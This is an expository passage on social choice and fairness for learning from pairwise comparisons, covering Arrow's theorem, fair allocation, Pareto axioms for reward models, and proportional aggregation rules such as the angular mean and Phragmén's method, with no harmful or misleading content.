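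Adding "toss a coin" as a third answer solves this problem. A score model can give the toss a higher score than a or b, because the preference for the toss doesn't depend on other cases. The model would fail only if it required the toss's score to be the average of the other two. Flanigan and Si consider only rules that don't use chance, so their results about local comparisons don't cover this option.

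### Twenty lottery tickets

In the basic problem in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), two equally deserving households, A and B, share 20 lottery tickets, one of which wins a cash prize. Household A already has the ten red tickets but did nothing to earn them. The participant divides the ten blue tickets between the households. Most people give all ten to B, so each household has a 50% chance of winning.

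The participant then learns that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again. If the earlier division stands, B will certainly win. In the experiment, the most common pattern was to even out the original chances and then split the blue tickets equally. But someone who plans to do this gives A a 75% chance from the start: 50% from the red tickets, plus half of the remaining 50%.

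Someone who cares only about who ends up with the prize, and considers the households equally deserving, would be indifferent between all divisions and might produce the pattern by accident. Andreoni and colleagues therefore checked how strongly people held their preferences, and found that most participants strictly preferred the divisions they chose. The pattern also didn't fade with experience.

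There are two main explanations. People may want each household to have an equal chance from the start, but fail to stick to the plan once they know more. Or they may follow a simple rule of equalising whatever chances remain. People of the first kind who foresee this failure should want to commit in advance, while people of the second kind should want to remain free to choose later.

About 40% of participants strictly preferred commitment and about 30% preferred flexibility. Taken alone, this slightly favours the first explanation. But the people who switched disproportionately wanted flexibility. Those least likely to switch were the most likely to choose commitment, and many of them may just have wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. In another test, participants had to give instructions for both stages before the draw. Many still gave B all the blue tickets and asked for an equal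 split if a blue ticket won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the simple rule is the most common attitude.

These participants behaved like a mother who agrees to toss the coin again. If they had valued the original draw because it gave both households a fair chance, they should have let B keep the winning ticket. They seem closer to the workers who evened out only the tokens on offer, because they equalised the current chances and ignored the chance A had already had.

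A survey about lotteries therefore needs to specify what respondents know about the draw. Andreoni and colleagues mention priority for organ transplants as one place the conflict could arise. Before a draw, people might support equal chances for two patients. If they later learned that one patient was about to win, many of them might ask for another draw.

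## Arrow's condition and the theory of fair allocation

A designer could ask the people who would receive the goods to rank the possible outcomes by their own preferences, instead of asking outsiders what would be fair. The designer must then combine these rankings into one. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can do this while meeting a few conditions that look mild. People's rankings can still support some judgements about distribution, though many economists concluded from the theorem that they never could. But the theorem matters for pairwise data, because one of Arrow's conditions limits which comparisons a method may use.

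### The theorem

Suppose that each member of a finite group ranks the same three or more options, with ties allowed. Together, their rankings form a profile. An aggregation method turns every possible profile into a social ranking, which must compare every pair of options and contain no cycles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, state the theorem using three definitions:

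- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking places x above y.
- Independence: take any two profiles and any two options, x and y. If each person ranks x against y the same way in both profiles, the social ranking of x against y must also be the same in both.
- Dictatorship: there is one person such that, whenever that person strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.

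Arrow proved that any method that accepts every profile and satisfies weak Pareto and independence is a dictatorship.

Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies independence but can fail to produce a social ranking. If three people rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence.

Independence relates a method's results on two profiles, so nobody can find a violation by looking at one set of answers. We also have to ask what the method would have done if somebody had ranked the other options differently.

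### Who is worse off

If we represent each person's ranking by numbers, with higher numbers for better options, Arrow's condition turns out to combine two restrictions. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that a method satisfies it exactly when it satisfies both of these:

- Rankings only: replacing one person's numbers with any others in the same order never changes the social ranking.
- Two options only: the social ranking of x and y depends only on the numbers people give to x and y.

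The rankings-only restriction rules out egalitarianism about wellbeing. Suppose person a prefers option x and person b prefers option y. An egalitarian will favour x if a is starving and b is comfortable, and y if their situations are reversed. But each person's ranking may be the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings must give the same answer. Endriss remarks that it may be reasonable to say that a person likes chocolate more than strawberries, but not that they like chocolate more than somebody else likes pumpkin pie.

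In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that methods can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using comparisons of wellbeing between people, while still considering only two options at a time. Which methods are possible then depends on which comparisons of wellbeing can be made. Suppose option x gives a wellbeing of 4 to person a and 5 to person b, and option y gives 2 to a and 9 to b. Maximin ranks x higher because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 2, while the sum ranks y higher, by 11 to 9.

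If we can compare only levels, we know who is better off but not by how much, so we could replace all the numbers with their logarithms. Maximin still ranks x first, but now the sum does too, by 3.00 to 2.89. The ranking by sum therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, while the maximin and leximin rankings do not.

If we can compare only gains and losses, we can add 5 to both of a's numbers, since the difference between them stays the same. The sum is still 2 points higher for y, but maximin switches from x to y because the smallest number is now 5 in x and 7 in y. An egalitarian who wants to help the worst-off therefore needs to compare levels, which a survey that collects only rankings doesn't measure.

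*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) applies this theory to AI agents that would make public decisions, such as setting tax rates. It measures social welfare by a power mean and reports that, given some "small technical assumptions", power means are the only methods that meet a list of standard conditions. The Gini-type ranking is not a power mean but meets those conditions when both levels and differences are comparable. The assumptions must therefore include separability across persons or something that implies it, which many egalitarians would not consider a small assumption.

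### Samuelson's chocolates

In 1977, the economist Paul Samuelson criticized a stronger condition, neutrality. Under neutrality, the social ranking of two options depends only on who prefers which, whatever the options are. Samuelson's example was a box of chocolates to be divided between two people who each want as many as possible.

Suppose person a has 100 chocolates and person b has none. Most people would think it better to give one to b. In this comparison a prefers (100, 0), b prefers (99, 1), and the social ranking follows b's preference. By neutrality, it must then follow b's preference whenever the two disagree. So (0, 100) is better than (50, 50), and b should have all the chocolates.

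If the first comparison is a tie, neutrality makes every disagreement a tie, including (50, 20) against (20, 30), and (20, 30) against (40, 10). The options (50, 20) and (40, 10) would therefore be equally good, although both people prefer (50, 20). Weak Pareto rules this out, so only a dictatorship of a or of b is left.

Arrow did not assume neutrality, but Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that the standard proof of his theorem derives it, in a step showing that a person who can settle one pair of options can settle every pair. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, assumed neutrality outright, which let them prove an impossibility for a single profile with sufficiently varied preferences. Samuelson replied that their axiom was "gratuitous" and that dictatorship followed from it too easily.

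Independence alone causes no problem in the chocolate example. Everyone wants more chocolates, so there is only one possible profile and no other to compare it with. Ranking divisions by the smaller of the two numbers satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. The same is true of 100 identical goods. But Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton proved in 1989 that Arrow's theorem holds again when there are several kinds of goods and people's tastes can differ, even if people care only about their own share and always want more of everything.

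### Envy and equivalent shares

Economists who study fair allocation look for ways to judge divisions of goods without measuring wellbeing. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. It is egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle of goods that every person finds just as good as their own share. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler introduced egalitarian equivalence in 1978.

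Suppose a and b are dividing ten apples and ten loaves. Under allocation x, a gets 8 apples and 1 loaf, and b gets 2 apples and 9 loaves. Under y, a gets 9 apples and 2 loaves, and b gets 1 apple and 8 loaves. Because a gets more of both goods under y and b gets less of both, a prefers y and b prefers x, whatever their tastes.

The table shows what happens under two sets of tastes. The brackets give the value, in loaves, that each person puts on their own share and then on the other person's.

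| Value of an apple | Allocation | Does a envy b? | Does b envy a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loaves to a, 1 to b | x | No (17, 13) | No (11, 9) |
| 2 loaves to a, 1 to b | y | No (20, 10) | Yes (9, 11) |
| 1 loaf to a, ½ to b | x | Yes (9, 11) | No (10, 5) |
| 1 loaf to a, ½ to b | y | No (11, 9) | No (8.5, 6.5) |

Allocation x is envy-free and y is not under the first set of tastes, and the reverse is true under the second. A method that ranks envy-free allocations above the rest must therefore reverse its ranking of x and y. This violates Arrow's independence condition, because a still prefers y to x and b still prefers x to y.

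The two sets of tastes differ in how each person ranks an allocation against the version in which a and b swap shares. Under the first set, a prefers x to its swapped version, and under the second, the reverse. Arrow's condition treats the swapped version as irrelevant when the choice is between x and y. A survey designer could get the missing information by asking each person, "Would you trade your share for theirs?"

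Egalitarian equivalence gives the same verdicts in this example. With the first tastes, both people find 6 apples and 5 loaves exactly as good as their shares under x. There is no such bundle for y, because it would have to contain a negative number of loaves. With the second tastes, both people find 5 apples and 6 loaves exactly as good as their shares under y, and there is no such bundle for x.

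No-envy does little to distinguish between allocations that all involve envy. If two patients need the same kidney, whoever goes without will envy the other, so the test can't settle who should get it. Pazner and Schmeidler's idea leads to a full ranking. Each person's share is worth the number of baskets, each holding one apple and one loaf, that the person would consider exactly as good. Allocations are ranked by their score, which is the smallest of these numbers. With the first tastes, a's share under x is worth 5.67 baskets and b's is worth 5.5, so x scores 5.5, while y scores 4.5. With the second tastes, x scores 4.5 and y scores 5.5.

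The method measures everyone's share in baskets, so it can compare people without comparing their wellbeing. But someone has to choose the mix of goods in the basket. If it held ten apples for every loaf, y would rank narrowly above x under the first set of tastes. An equal mix seems natural when there are as many apples as loaves, though a person who hardly eats bread might object that it arbitrarily makes their share look small or large.

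### How much more information is enough

Arrow's condition lets a method use almost no information about people's tastes, and the basket method uses a little more. In *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments* (2003, published as a journal article in 2005), Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma work out how much is needed. They keep weak Pareto and weaken independence in stages, each of which lets the social ranking of x and y depend on one more kind of information about how people value their shares in x and y.

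| Additional information about each person | What is possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only dictatorship |
| The rates at which they would trade one good for another, starting from each share | Only dictatorship |
| The bundles they find as good as each share, within the total goods needed for x or y | Only dictatorship |
| The bundles they find as good as each share, within a fixed distance of it | No dictator, but no equal treatment of people |
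| The number of baskets they find as good as each share | Equal treatment of people |
| All the bundles they find as good as each share | Equal treatment of people |

Anonymity, or equal treatment of people, means that exchanging two people's tastes along with their shares makes no difference. The fourth row shows why avoiding a dictator isn't enough. In the paper's example, the first person decides unless both options leave them with very little, in which case the second person decides. This method has no dictator, but the first person loses control when they would be poor either way.

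The fifth row is encouraging for survey designers because a method needs only one number for each share. But that number has to come from a comparison with a bundle that may be far from anything on offer, and more detail about bundles close to the shares would not replace it.

A companion paper, *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation* (Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma, 2002), considers methods that only separate acceptable allocations from unacceptable ones. This separation already ranks allocations in two tiers, so if such methods escape Arrow's theorem, they must violate one of its conditions. The paper shows that the main one is independence, whereas economists had usually attributed the success of fair allocation theory to its not trying to rank every allocation.

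Its argument uses the allocation that gives everything to one person. Whatever people's tastes are, that person prefers it to every other allocation, and nobody else prefers it to any. People's rankings of this allocation against each alternative therefore never change, so under independence its position relative to each alternative can't change either. A two-tier method must then pick the same allocations whatever people's tastes are. If it must also be efficient and treat people alike, it can only approve the allocations in which one person gets everything.

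The usual explanation is still partly right, because two-tier methods need less information than full rankings. The trading rates in the table are enough to identify allocations that could result if everyone had an equal budget and bought what they liked at market prices. These allocations are efficient, and also envy-free because everyone could have afforded anyone else's share.

Fleurbaey and colleagues report that in 1996 Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet found many methods of constructing full rankings that satisfy weak Pareto and anonymity. These methods use all the bundles that people find as good as their shares. Fleurbaey and Maniquet develop this approach in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* for economies described by people's tastes and the total goods available, with no measure of wellbeing.

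Such methods can also favour the worse-off in a limited way. If two people have the same tastes and both prefer the first person's share to the second's, we can say that the second person is worse off without measuring how either feels. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that under some of these methods, narrowing the gap between two such people is always an improvement when nobody else is affected. When tastes differ, who counts as worse off depends on the basket or on some other standard that the designer chooses.

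### When one person ranks the distributions

Arrow's problem doesn't arise for a single respondent who has a consistent ranking of whole distributions. The respondent is trivially the "dictator", but this is harmless when the aim is to learn that person's own view of fairness. They may use any information about a and b, including how well off each is and whether either would want to swap. If local comparisons fail to reveal the respondent's egalitarianism, the cause is the missing background rule rather than Arrow's theorem.

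Samuelson made a related defence of the welfare functions economists had used before Arrow. He thought an "ethical observer" needed to rank outcomes for only one actual profile, so a theorem about many profiles didn't apply. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this beside the point, because Samuelson wanted every society to have such a function, whatever its profile. They think the real dispute is whether the rankings for different profiles must be related as independence requires. They still side with him, because the basket method, which depends only on people's preferences and has no dictator, is a function of the kind he wanted.

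### Arrow-style axioms for reward models

Several recent papers on language models test whether a fitted reward respects the people or principles behind the comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters and studies a version of the Pareto condition under which a reply that every principle favours must receive the higher reward.

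A reward fitted in the usual way can violate this condition. Disagreement among voters limits how large the reward's weights can be, and the fit may put that limited weight on the features that matter in most comparisons. The reward can then misrank a close pair even when all the voters agree about it. A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the violation can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree. Hollender and Kraiczy recover the condition for linear rewards in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly.

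In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a simpler example of the limits of linear rewards. If a single feature describes three replies, with values of 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can never rank the middle reply first, even if everyone prefers it. They measure how large a correction each reply would need. On a dataset of human judgements, their fitting method produced about 16% fewer violations of the Pareto and majority conditions than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

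Other failures come from the disagreement itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of answers favour the first reply over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. The differences between the three scores must add up to zero around this cycle, but each two-thirds majority requires a difference of log 2, so no scores can fit. Giving the model more detail about the replies can make the problem worse by exposing cycles that a cruder description had hidden.

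*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that adding a near-copy of a reply can also change the ranking, because a Bradley–Terry fit can share the Borda count's sensitivity to which other replies are in the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the data then gains a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two replies and B wins 70%, so B overtakes A even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

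These defects in how reward models combine opinions have little to do with whether the data contain a principle about the whole distribution. Cycles and near-copies need at least three options, and each case in the running example has only two. The Pareto condition can make matters worse when a designer applies it one case at a time. Respondents who want a to get 55% of the goods and who average over background rules lean towards a on every good. If they all answer without noise, they unanimously favour a in every case, so the condition requires the reward model to score a above b every time. As a result, a gets all 100 goods, which none of the respondents wanted.

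## Fairness among the people whose comparisons are pooled

When respondents disagree, a designer has to decide how much each of them should influence the rule. This decision distributes influence among respondents rather than goods among recipients. The rule might follow the majority in every case, or follow each group some of the time.

### One answer per person

Datasets for training language models typically don't record who gave which answer, according to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. A learner therefore has to treat 10,000 answers as if each came from a different person. The paper works out what a learner can infer from such data. It assumes that every option has a list of numerical features and that a person's liking for an option is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that differ from person to person.

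Suppose people compare food pantries that differ in size and in how long they have been open. We can draw the weights each person gives these two features as an arrow of length 1. An arrow pointing east means that the person favours large pantries, west means small ones, north means long-established ones and south means new ones. We can also draw the difference between two pantries as an arrow, which points east if the first pantry is larger and they are equally old. A person picks the first pantry if their own arrow is less than 90 degrees from the arrow for that difference.

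Each person thus picks the first pantry for exactly half of all possible directions, and the middle of that half is the direction of their own arrow. If a designer asks questions in random directions and averages the directions in which the person picked the first pantry, counting the other answers as zero, the result is a shortened copy of that person's arrow. If every answer comes from a different person, the same calculation gives the average arrow of the population, which is all a designer needs to find the option that people like most on average.

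Knowing how much people disagree on each question doesn't show how their preferences are distributed. Suppose half the people in one population care only about large pantries and the other half only about small ones, while in another population people's preferences are spread evenly in all directions. If indifferent people toss a coin, both populations split 50–50 on each individual question. More respondents would not help, because the percentages would stay the same.

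This matters to anyone who wants to avoid leaving some respondents very unhappy. In the split population, a rule that favours large pantries pleases half the people and upsets the rest, while a rule that favours long-established ones leaves everybody indifferent. The average liking is zero either way. If the population were instead split between old and new pantries, the second rule would be the divisive one, and the answers would still be 50–50. A designer who maximised, for example, average liking minus a penalty for the spread in liking would choose opposite rules for these two populations, but couldn't tell from the data which population had answered.

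### Two answers per person

A second question solves the problem if the designer knows that the same person answered both. If the first question's arrow points due east and the second's points 60 degrees north of east, the first pantry in the second question is both larger and older. In the split population, each person's two answers then agree, because people who favour large pantries pick the first pantry both times and people who favour small ones pick the second.

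In the evenly spread population, each question divides the circle in half, and the two dividing lines are 60 degrees apart. People whose arrows fall in the two 60-degree slices between the lines give different answers to the two questions. They make up a third of the population, so only two-thirds of people give the same answer to both.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that knowing two answers from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, however many features there are. If we count each answer as +1 or −1, the answers of two people with exactly opposite views always cancel out on a single question. Replacing them with another such pair changes the distribution of views but not the percentage of people giving each answer, so we can't detect the change from single answers. Multiplying two answers from the same person recovers this information, because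 reversing a person's views flips the sign of both answers and leaves their product unchanged. The products for two people with opposite views therefore add up instead of cancelling.

Measuring the spread of people's views takes roughly as many respondents as measuring the average, but finer details can take far more. One such detail is the fourth moment. The paper's upper bound on the number of respondents needed to measure it grows with the square of the number of features if each person answers four questions, and with roughly the fourteenth power if each person answers two.

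Asking how strongly people feel can replace the second question. Suppose a preference counts as strong when the two arrows are within 60 degrees of each other. In the evenly spread population, a third of people will strongly prefer the first pantry whatever the question. In the population split over size, half will strongly prefer the first pantry if it is larger, and nobody will if it is older but the same size. For almost any threshold, one such answer per person is enough to identify the whole distribution. However, the designer must control how big the differences between options are, and everyone must mean the same thing by "strongly".

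The results for pairs of answers also depend on several assumptions:

- Liking is a weighted sum of features, so every respondent has a score model and nobody's view of one case depends on the others.
- For any direction, the designer can find two options that differ in that direction.
- The designer knows which answers came from the same person.
- Everybody's arrow has the same length, so nobody counts as caring more than anybody else.

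The results still hold when people make errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that each person's errors on the two questions are independent. The fourth assumption is harder to defend when the aim is to reduce inequality, because these comparisons can't show that one person cares deeply about the rule and another hardly at all.

Linking one person's answers is often easy. Noothigattu and colleagues report that each session on the Moral Machine website contained 13 dilemmas. Its data therefore has many more than two answers per visitor, although the site generated the dilemmas and didn't choose them for this purpose.

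Linking each person's answers would also help a little with the 100 identical goods. If the pooled answers are 50–50, half the respondents may always favour a and half b, or everyone may be choosing at random. A person's answers about goods 37 and 38 would always agree in the first case, but only half the time in the second. Linked answers still wouldn't show whether people who choose at random are committed egalitarians or people who don't care.

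### How averaging can shut out a minority

A designer who knows everyone's weights must still combine them. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of Moral Machine visitors, which amounts to using the population's average arrow. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how this averaging affects a minority. They consider two groups, each with members who all agree with one another, and cases that are equally likely to differ in any direction. The groups then disagree on half of all cases if their arrows are 90 degrees apart, and on all cases if their arrows are 180 degrees apart.

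A minority of 40% might expect to win 40% of the disputed cases. Under averaging, their model gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 11.0% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

When the groups mostly agree, averaging their preference vectors lets each group decide a share of the disputed cases roughly proportional to its size. As the groups diverge, the opposing parts of their vectors cancel, and the average points increasingly in the majority's direction. The minority therefore loses the largest share of disputed cases when those cases are most numerous. But the average vector also selects the outcomes people like most on average, so a designer who cares only about that average has no reason to object.

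The result is worse if people misreport their weights to gain influence. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly along its own true arrow. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in any equilibrium where each group makes one definite report and neither wants to change it. With a 40% minority, such an equilibrium exists only when the groups are less than about 138 degrees apart. In it, the minority reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority cancels the effect by tilting its own report about 42 degrees the other way. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people can misreport in this way without colluding, as long as they know how large the groups are and where the average points.

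Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. The designer could instead pick one respondent at random and use that person's weights. Nobody then gains by lying, and the minority has a 40% chance of having its weights used. But if the designer draws only once, one group wins every dispute from then on. Over time, each group wins disputes in proportion to its size only if the designer draws again for each case, and many people would find that an odd way to decide whom a car should spare.

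### The angular mean

Baharav and colleagues looked for a proportional rule that uses the same weights in every case and doesn't rely on chance. They propose the angular mean, the arrow that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows, with each group counted according to its size. With two groups, this arrow lies between them and divides the angle in proportion. For a 40% minority, it is 40% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 40% of the disputed cases in every row of the table. (In the last row there is more than one such arrow, and the designer can pick any of them.)

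Baharav and colleagues prove that, with many groups and many features, the angular mean is at most (1 − α) × 180 degrees from the arrow of a group with share α. If cases are equally likely to differ in any direction, the rule therefore agrees with that group in at least a share α of comparisons over the long run. This guarantee is weaker than one that gives each group its proportional share of the disputed comparisons, because comparisons on which everyone agrees also count towards it.

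This result depends heavily on the symmetry condition. If 60% of people care only about large pantries and 40% only about small ones, the angular mean gives about three times as much weight to how long a pantry has been open as to its size, although nobody cares how long it has been open. It satisfies both groups by letting an unrelated feature decide most cases, much as a lottery would. In this example, the average liking gained per decision is about 69% lower than under averaging. If all the pantries had been open for the same length of time, that feature could not decide any cases, so one group would win every time.

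Baharav and colleagues consider the condition natural in many settings, such as when features are independent and expressed as population percentiles. That example meets the condition only approximately, because two such features fill a square rather than a disc. The angular mean also stayed proportional in their tests on less symmetric cases.

However, no fixed set of weights can be proportional in every batch of cases. Suppose a rule must rank three pantries that differ only in size, and a third of the people favour smaller pantries while the rest favour larger ones. There are three pairs to rank, so a proportional ranking would match the minority's preference on one. But any fixed weight on size ranks the pantries from largest to smallest or the reverse, which matches the minority's preference on either none of the pairs or all three. A more flexible rule could rank the middle pantry first,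 then the largest, then the smallest, which matches the minority's preference on exactly one pair.

Baharav and colleagues prove that some version of this problem exists for every batch of three or more items, but that it shrinks as batches grow. They define a group's level as its agreement with the rule divided by its fair share, so a level of 1 is exactly proportional. For two groups of 60% and 40%, the lower of the two levels in each batch, averaged across batches, is at most about 0.21 below the long-run figure with batches of 100 and at most 0.07 below it with batches of 1,000.

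They also tested several rules on weights that earlier studies had estimated from real answers. People mostly agreed in the original data, so every rule easily passed, and the angular mean was within 1.2 degrees of the ordinary average. To create more conflict, they kept only the two features that produced the most varied angles between people. The table shows the long-run level of the worst-served person. The last column is for Proportional Sequential Borda, which ranks each batch one item at a time and reduces the influence of people who have just got their way.

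| Data | Sets of weights | Angular mean, all features | Averaging, two features | Angular mean, two features | Sequential Borda, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | 19 | 11 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 135 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 111 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30 |

Averaging fails in two of the three altered datasets, while the angular mean passes in all three. But a rule can pass and still rarely agree with some people. The theorem treats people as a group only if their weights are identical, which is rare in a real survey. With 404 people, each person's fair share is about 0.25% of comparisons, so a level of 3.3 means that the rule agrees with the worst-served person less than 1% of the time. Sequential Borda agrees with its worst-served person about 19% of the time on the same data, but it does not use fixed weights.

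### Keeping track of who has had their way

A rule that takes earlier decisions into account can respond to agreement between people whose weights differ. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study a series of decisions in which each voter approves some of the options every time. Under ordinary majority voting, if 51% of the voters always agree, they can make all the decisions. Chandak and colleagues instead require that any group with a share α of the voters, if it can agree on an option in a share β of the rounds, get roughly a share αβ of the decisions. Nobody has to define the groups in advance.

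Their simplest rule is based on a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the rule divides among the voters who approve of the result. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest load among those voters as low as possible. Suppose 60 respondents always want a to get the next good and 40 always want b to. The first good goes to a, because a load of 1/60 per supporter is less than 1/40. The second goes to b, because giving it to a would raise the load of a's supporters to 2/60. The third goes to a, the next two go one to each, and the pattern then repeats, so a gets 60 of the 100 goods. When groups don't overlap, this is the same as Jefferson's method for dividing seats, with supporters in place of population.

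Overlapping groups are harder to serve. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, ten voters make ten decisions, and the same six voters approve option c every time. Four of the six also approve a, and the other two also approve b. The remaining four voters approve a, b or both, so Phragmén's rule alternates between a and b and never chooses c. Each of the six approves of five decisions, although a group of six might expect at least one of its members to approve of six.

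Two other rules avoid this failure but need more information. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter the same budget to spend on decisions, and requires the number of rounds to be fixed in advance. Proportional Approval Voting chooses all the decisions together, so it needs everyone's votes in every round before it starts. It counts a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and maximises the total, which favours voters who have got their way less often. It gives the strongest guarantees of the three rules, including to groups that agree in only some of the rounds.

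Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. Thirteen answers are too few to model one person accurately, so they fitted a model to each of 197 countries and used the models' predictions as votes in 100 rounds of 100 options each, chosen to produce disagreement. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from every country. Even with this balanced data, the single model did not blend the countries' views proportionally, and it chose the most popular option in 84% of rounds. Under the proportional rules, approval was much more evenly spread across countries, and the countries at the 25th percentile got more decisions they approved of.

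They also applied the rules to ballots from US elections in California and Colorado, treating the contests on each ballot as a series of decisions. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than the actual method did, and average satisfaction was almost as high. So proportionality doesn't always reduce average satisfaction as much as it did in the example of the two opposed groups.

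Rules that depend on past decisions can violate equal treatment. If goods 37 and 38 are identical, Phragmén's rule may give them to different people because the allocation of good 37 affects the next decision. The angular mean uses fixed weights, so it always decides identical cases the same way.

### A proportional division from a fixed score

Giving respondents proportional influence doesn't guarantee that recipients get proportional shares. Respondents who all want recipient *a* to receive 60% of the goods, and who average over background rules, lean towards *a* every time. Models of them would therefore all vote for *a*, and even Phragmén's rule would give *a* everything.

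But a fixed score could have given these respondents what they wanted. Suppose each good is a food donation, and x measures how much closer the donor is to a than to b, with values spread evenly from −1 to 1. A rule that gives the donation to a whenever x + 0.2 is positive will give a about 60 of the 100 donations. This rule doesn't depend on earlier decisions and treats identical cases alike, yet it would fully satisfy a respondent who cares only about the 60–40 division.

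Local comparisons would not lead a learner to this rule. Such a respondent doesn't care about distance, so they lean towards a by the same small amount whether x is −1 or 1, and a score fitted to their answers would ignore x. If the target were 50–50, the rule "give it to whoever is closer" would achieve it, but the respondent's answers would show no preference. The designer has to learn the target share in some other way and can then choose the constant in the score to match it.

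The constant is right only for the distances the designer expected. If several donors near *a* closed and all the remaining donors were nearer to *b*, with x evenly spread from −1 to 0, the same rule would give *a* only 20% of the donations until somebody noticed the totals and changed the score.

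## Comparing whole rules instead of single decisions

Someone who wants 100 goods divided evenly between two recipients cannot say who should get good 37 considered alone, but can say that a 50–50 division is better than giving everything to one recipient. If a person can compare any two rules and their preferences never form a cycle, their answers give a complete ranking of the rules, whatever principles lie behind it. Pairwise comparisons can therefore express proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment, as long as the options are whole rules.

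The drawback is the number of rules, which is 2^20 = 1,048,576 for twenty cases with two possible outputs each. Without assumptions, finding the best rule takes at least 1,048,575 comparisons, or about 2,900 hours at ten seconds each. A score model would need only one error-free answer per case, or 20 in all, because it assumes that no case affects another.

A learner that compares whole rules has to make some other assumption. If the 20 goods are alike and the respondent cares only about how many a gets, there are just 21 divisions to consider. If the respondent also has a favourite division and likes others less the further they are from it, five questions are enough. The designer might start by asking whether a should get 10 goods or 11, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining divisions. Pardeshi and colleagues similarly assumed that a policy maker ranks distributions by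 a power mean.

### Error rates in each group

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into classes, such as creditworthy and not creditworthy. Its error rates describe the rule as a whole, so a question about two sets of error rates is a rule-level comparison. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, use such questions to learn how a person trades accuracy against fairness between groups. They assume that the person judges a classifier by a cost, with lower costs being better:

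cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted sum of overall error rates) + λ × (weighted sum of gaps between groups)

A gap is the absolute difference between two groups' rates for the same kind of error. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gaps matter.

Suppose two groups contain equally many creditworthy applicants, and the respondent cares only about wrongful rejections. One classifier wrongly rejects 10% of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and 20% in the second. Another wrongly rejects 18% in both. The first classifier has a lower overall rate, 15%, but a gap of 10 points. The respondent prefers the second classifier if 18(1 − λ) is less than 15(1 − λ) + 10λ, which requires a λ above about 0.23. If the second classifier wrongly rejected 22% in both groups, λ would have to be above about 0.41. Someone who prefers equal rates at 18% but not at 22% therefore has a λ between about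 0.23 and 0.41.

Usually the designer doesn't know the weights on the different errors and gaps either. Hiranandani and colleagues find everything in three steps.

1. They give all groups the same error rates in every question. The gaps are then zero, so the answers depend only on the errors. A search that repeatedly halves the range of possible weights shows how bad the respondent thinks each kind of error is.
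2. They give one group the rates of a trivial classifier that puts everybody in the same class, and vary the other group's rates. The trivial classifier's error rates are all 0% or 100%, so the designer knows in advance which group has the higher rate. Each gap becomes an ordinary subtraction, and the same search works again. Once the designer allows for the error weights from the first step, the answers give the weights on the gaps.
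3. They take two guesses at λ, calculate which rates would be optimal under each, and ask the respondent to choose between them. The answer shows which part of the range to discard.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, but it can still be very large. By the formula for the paper's simulations, two classes and two groups require several hundred questions, and five classes and five groups require tens of thousands. A computer gave all the answers in the paper's tests, and the method closely recovered the simulated respondents' weights. On four real datasets, the learned weights also ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the true weights did, while standard choices such as equal weights did worse.

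Because the method uses only rates, it treats two classifiers with the same rates as equally good. It therefore can't detect a concern that similar individuals should get the same decision. Detecting that concern requires questions about pairs of cases. The groups must also be known in advance and must not overlap.

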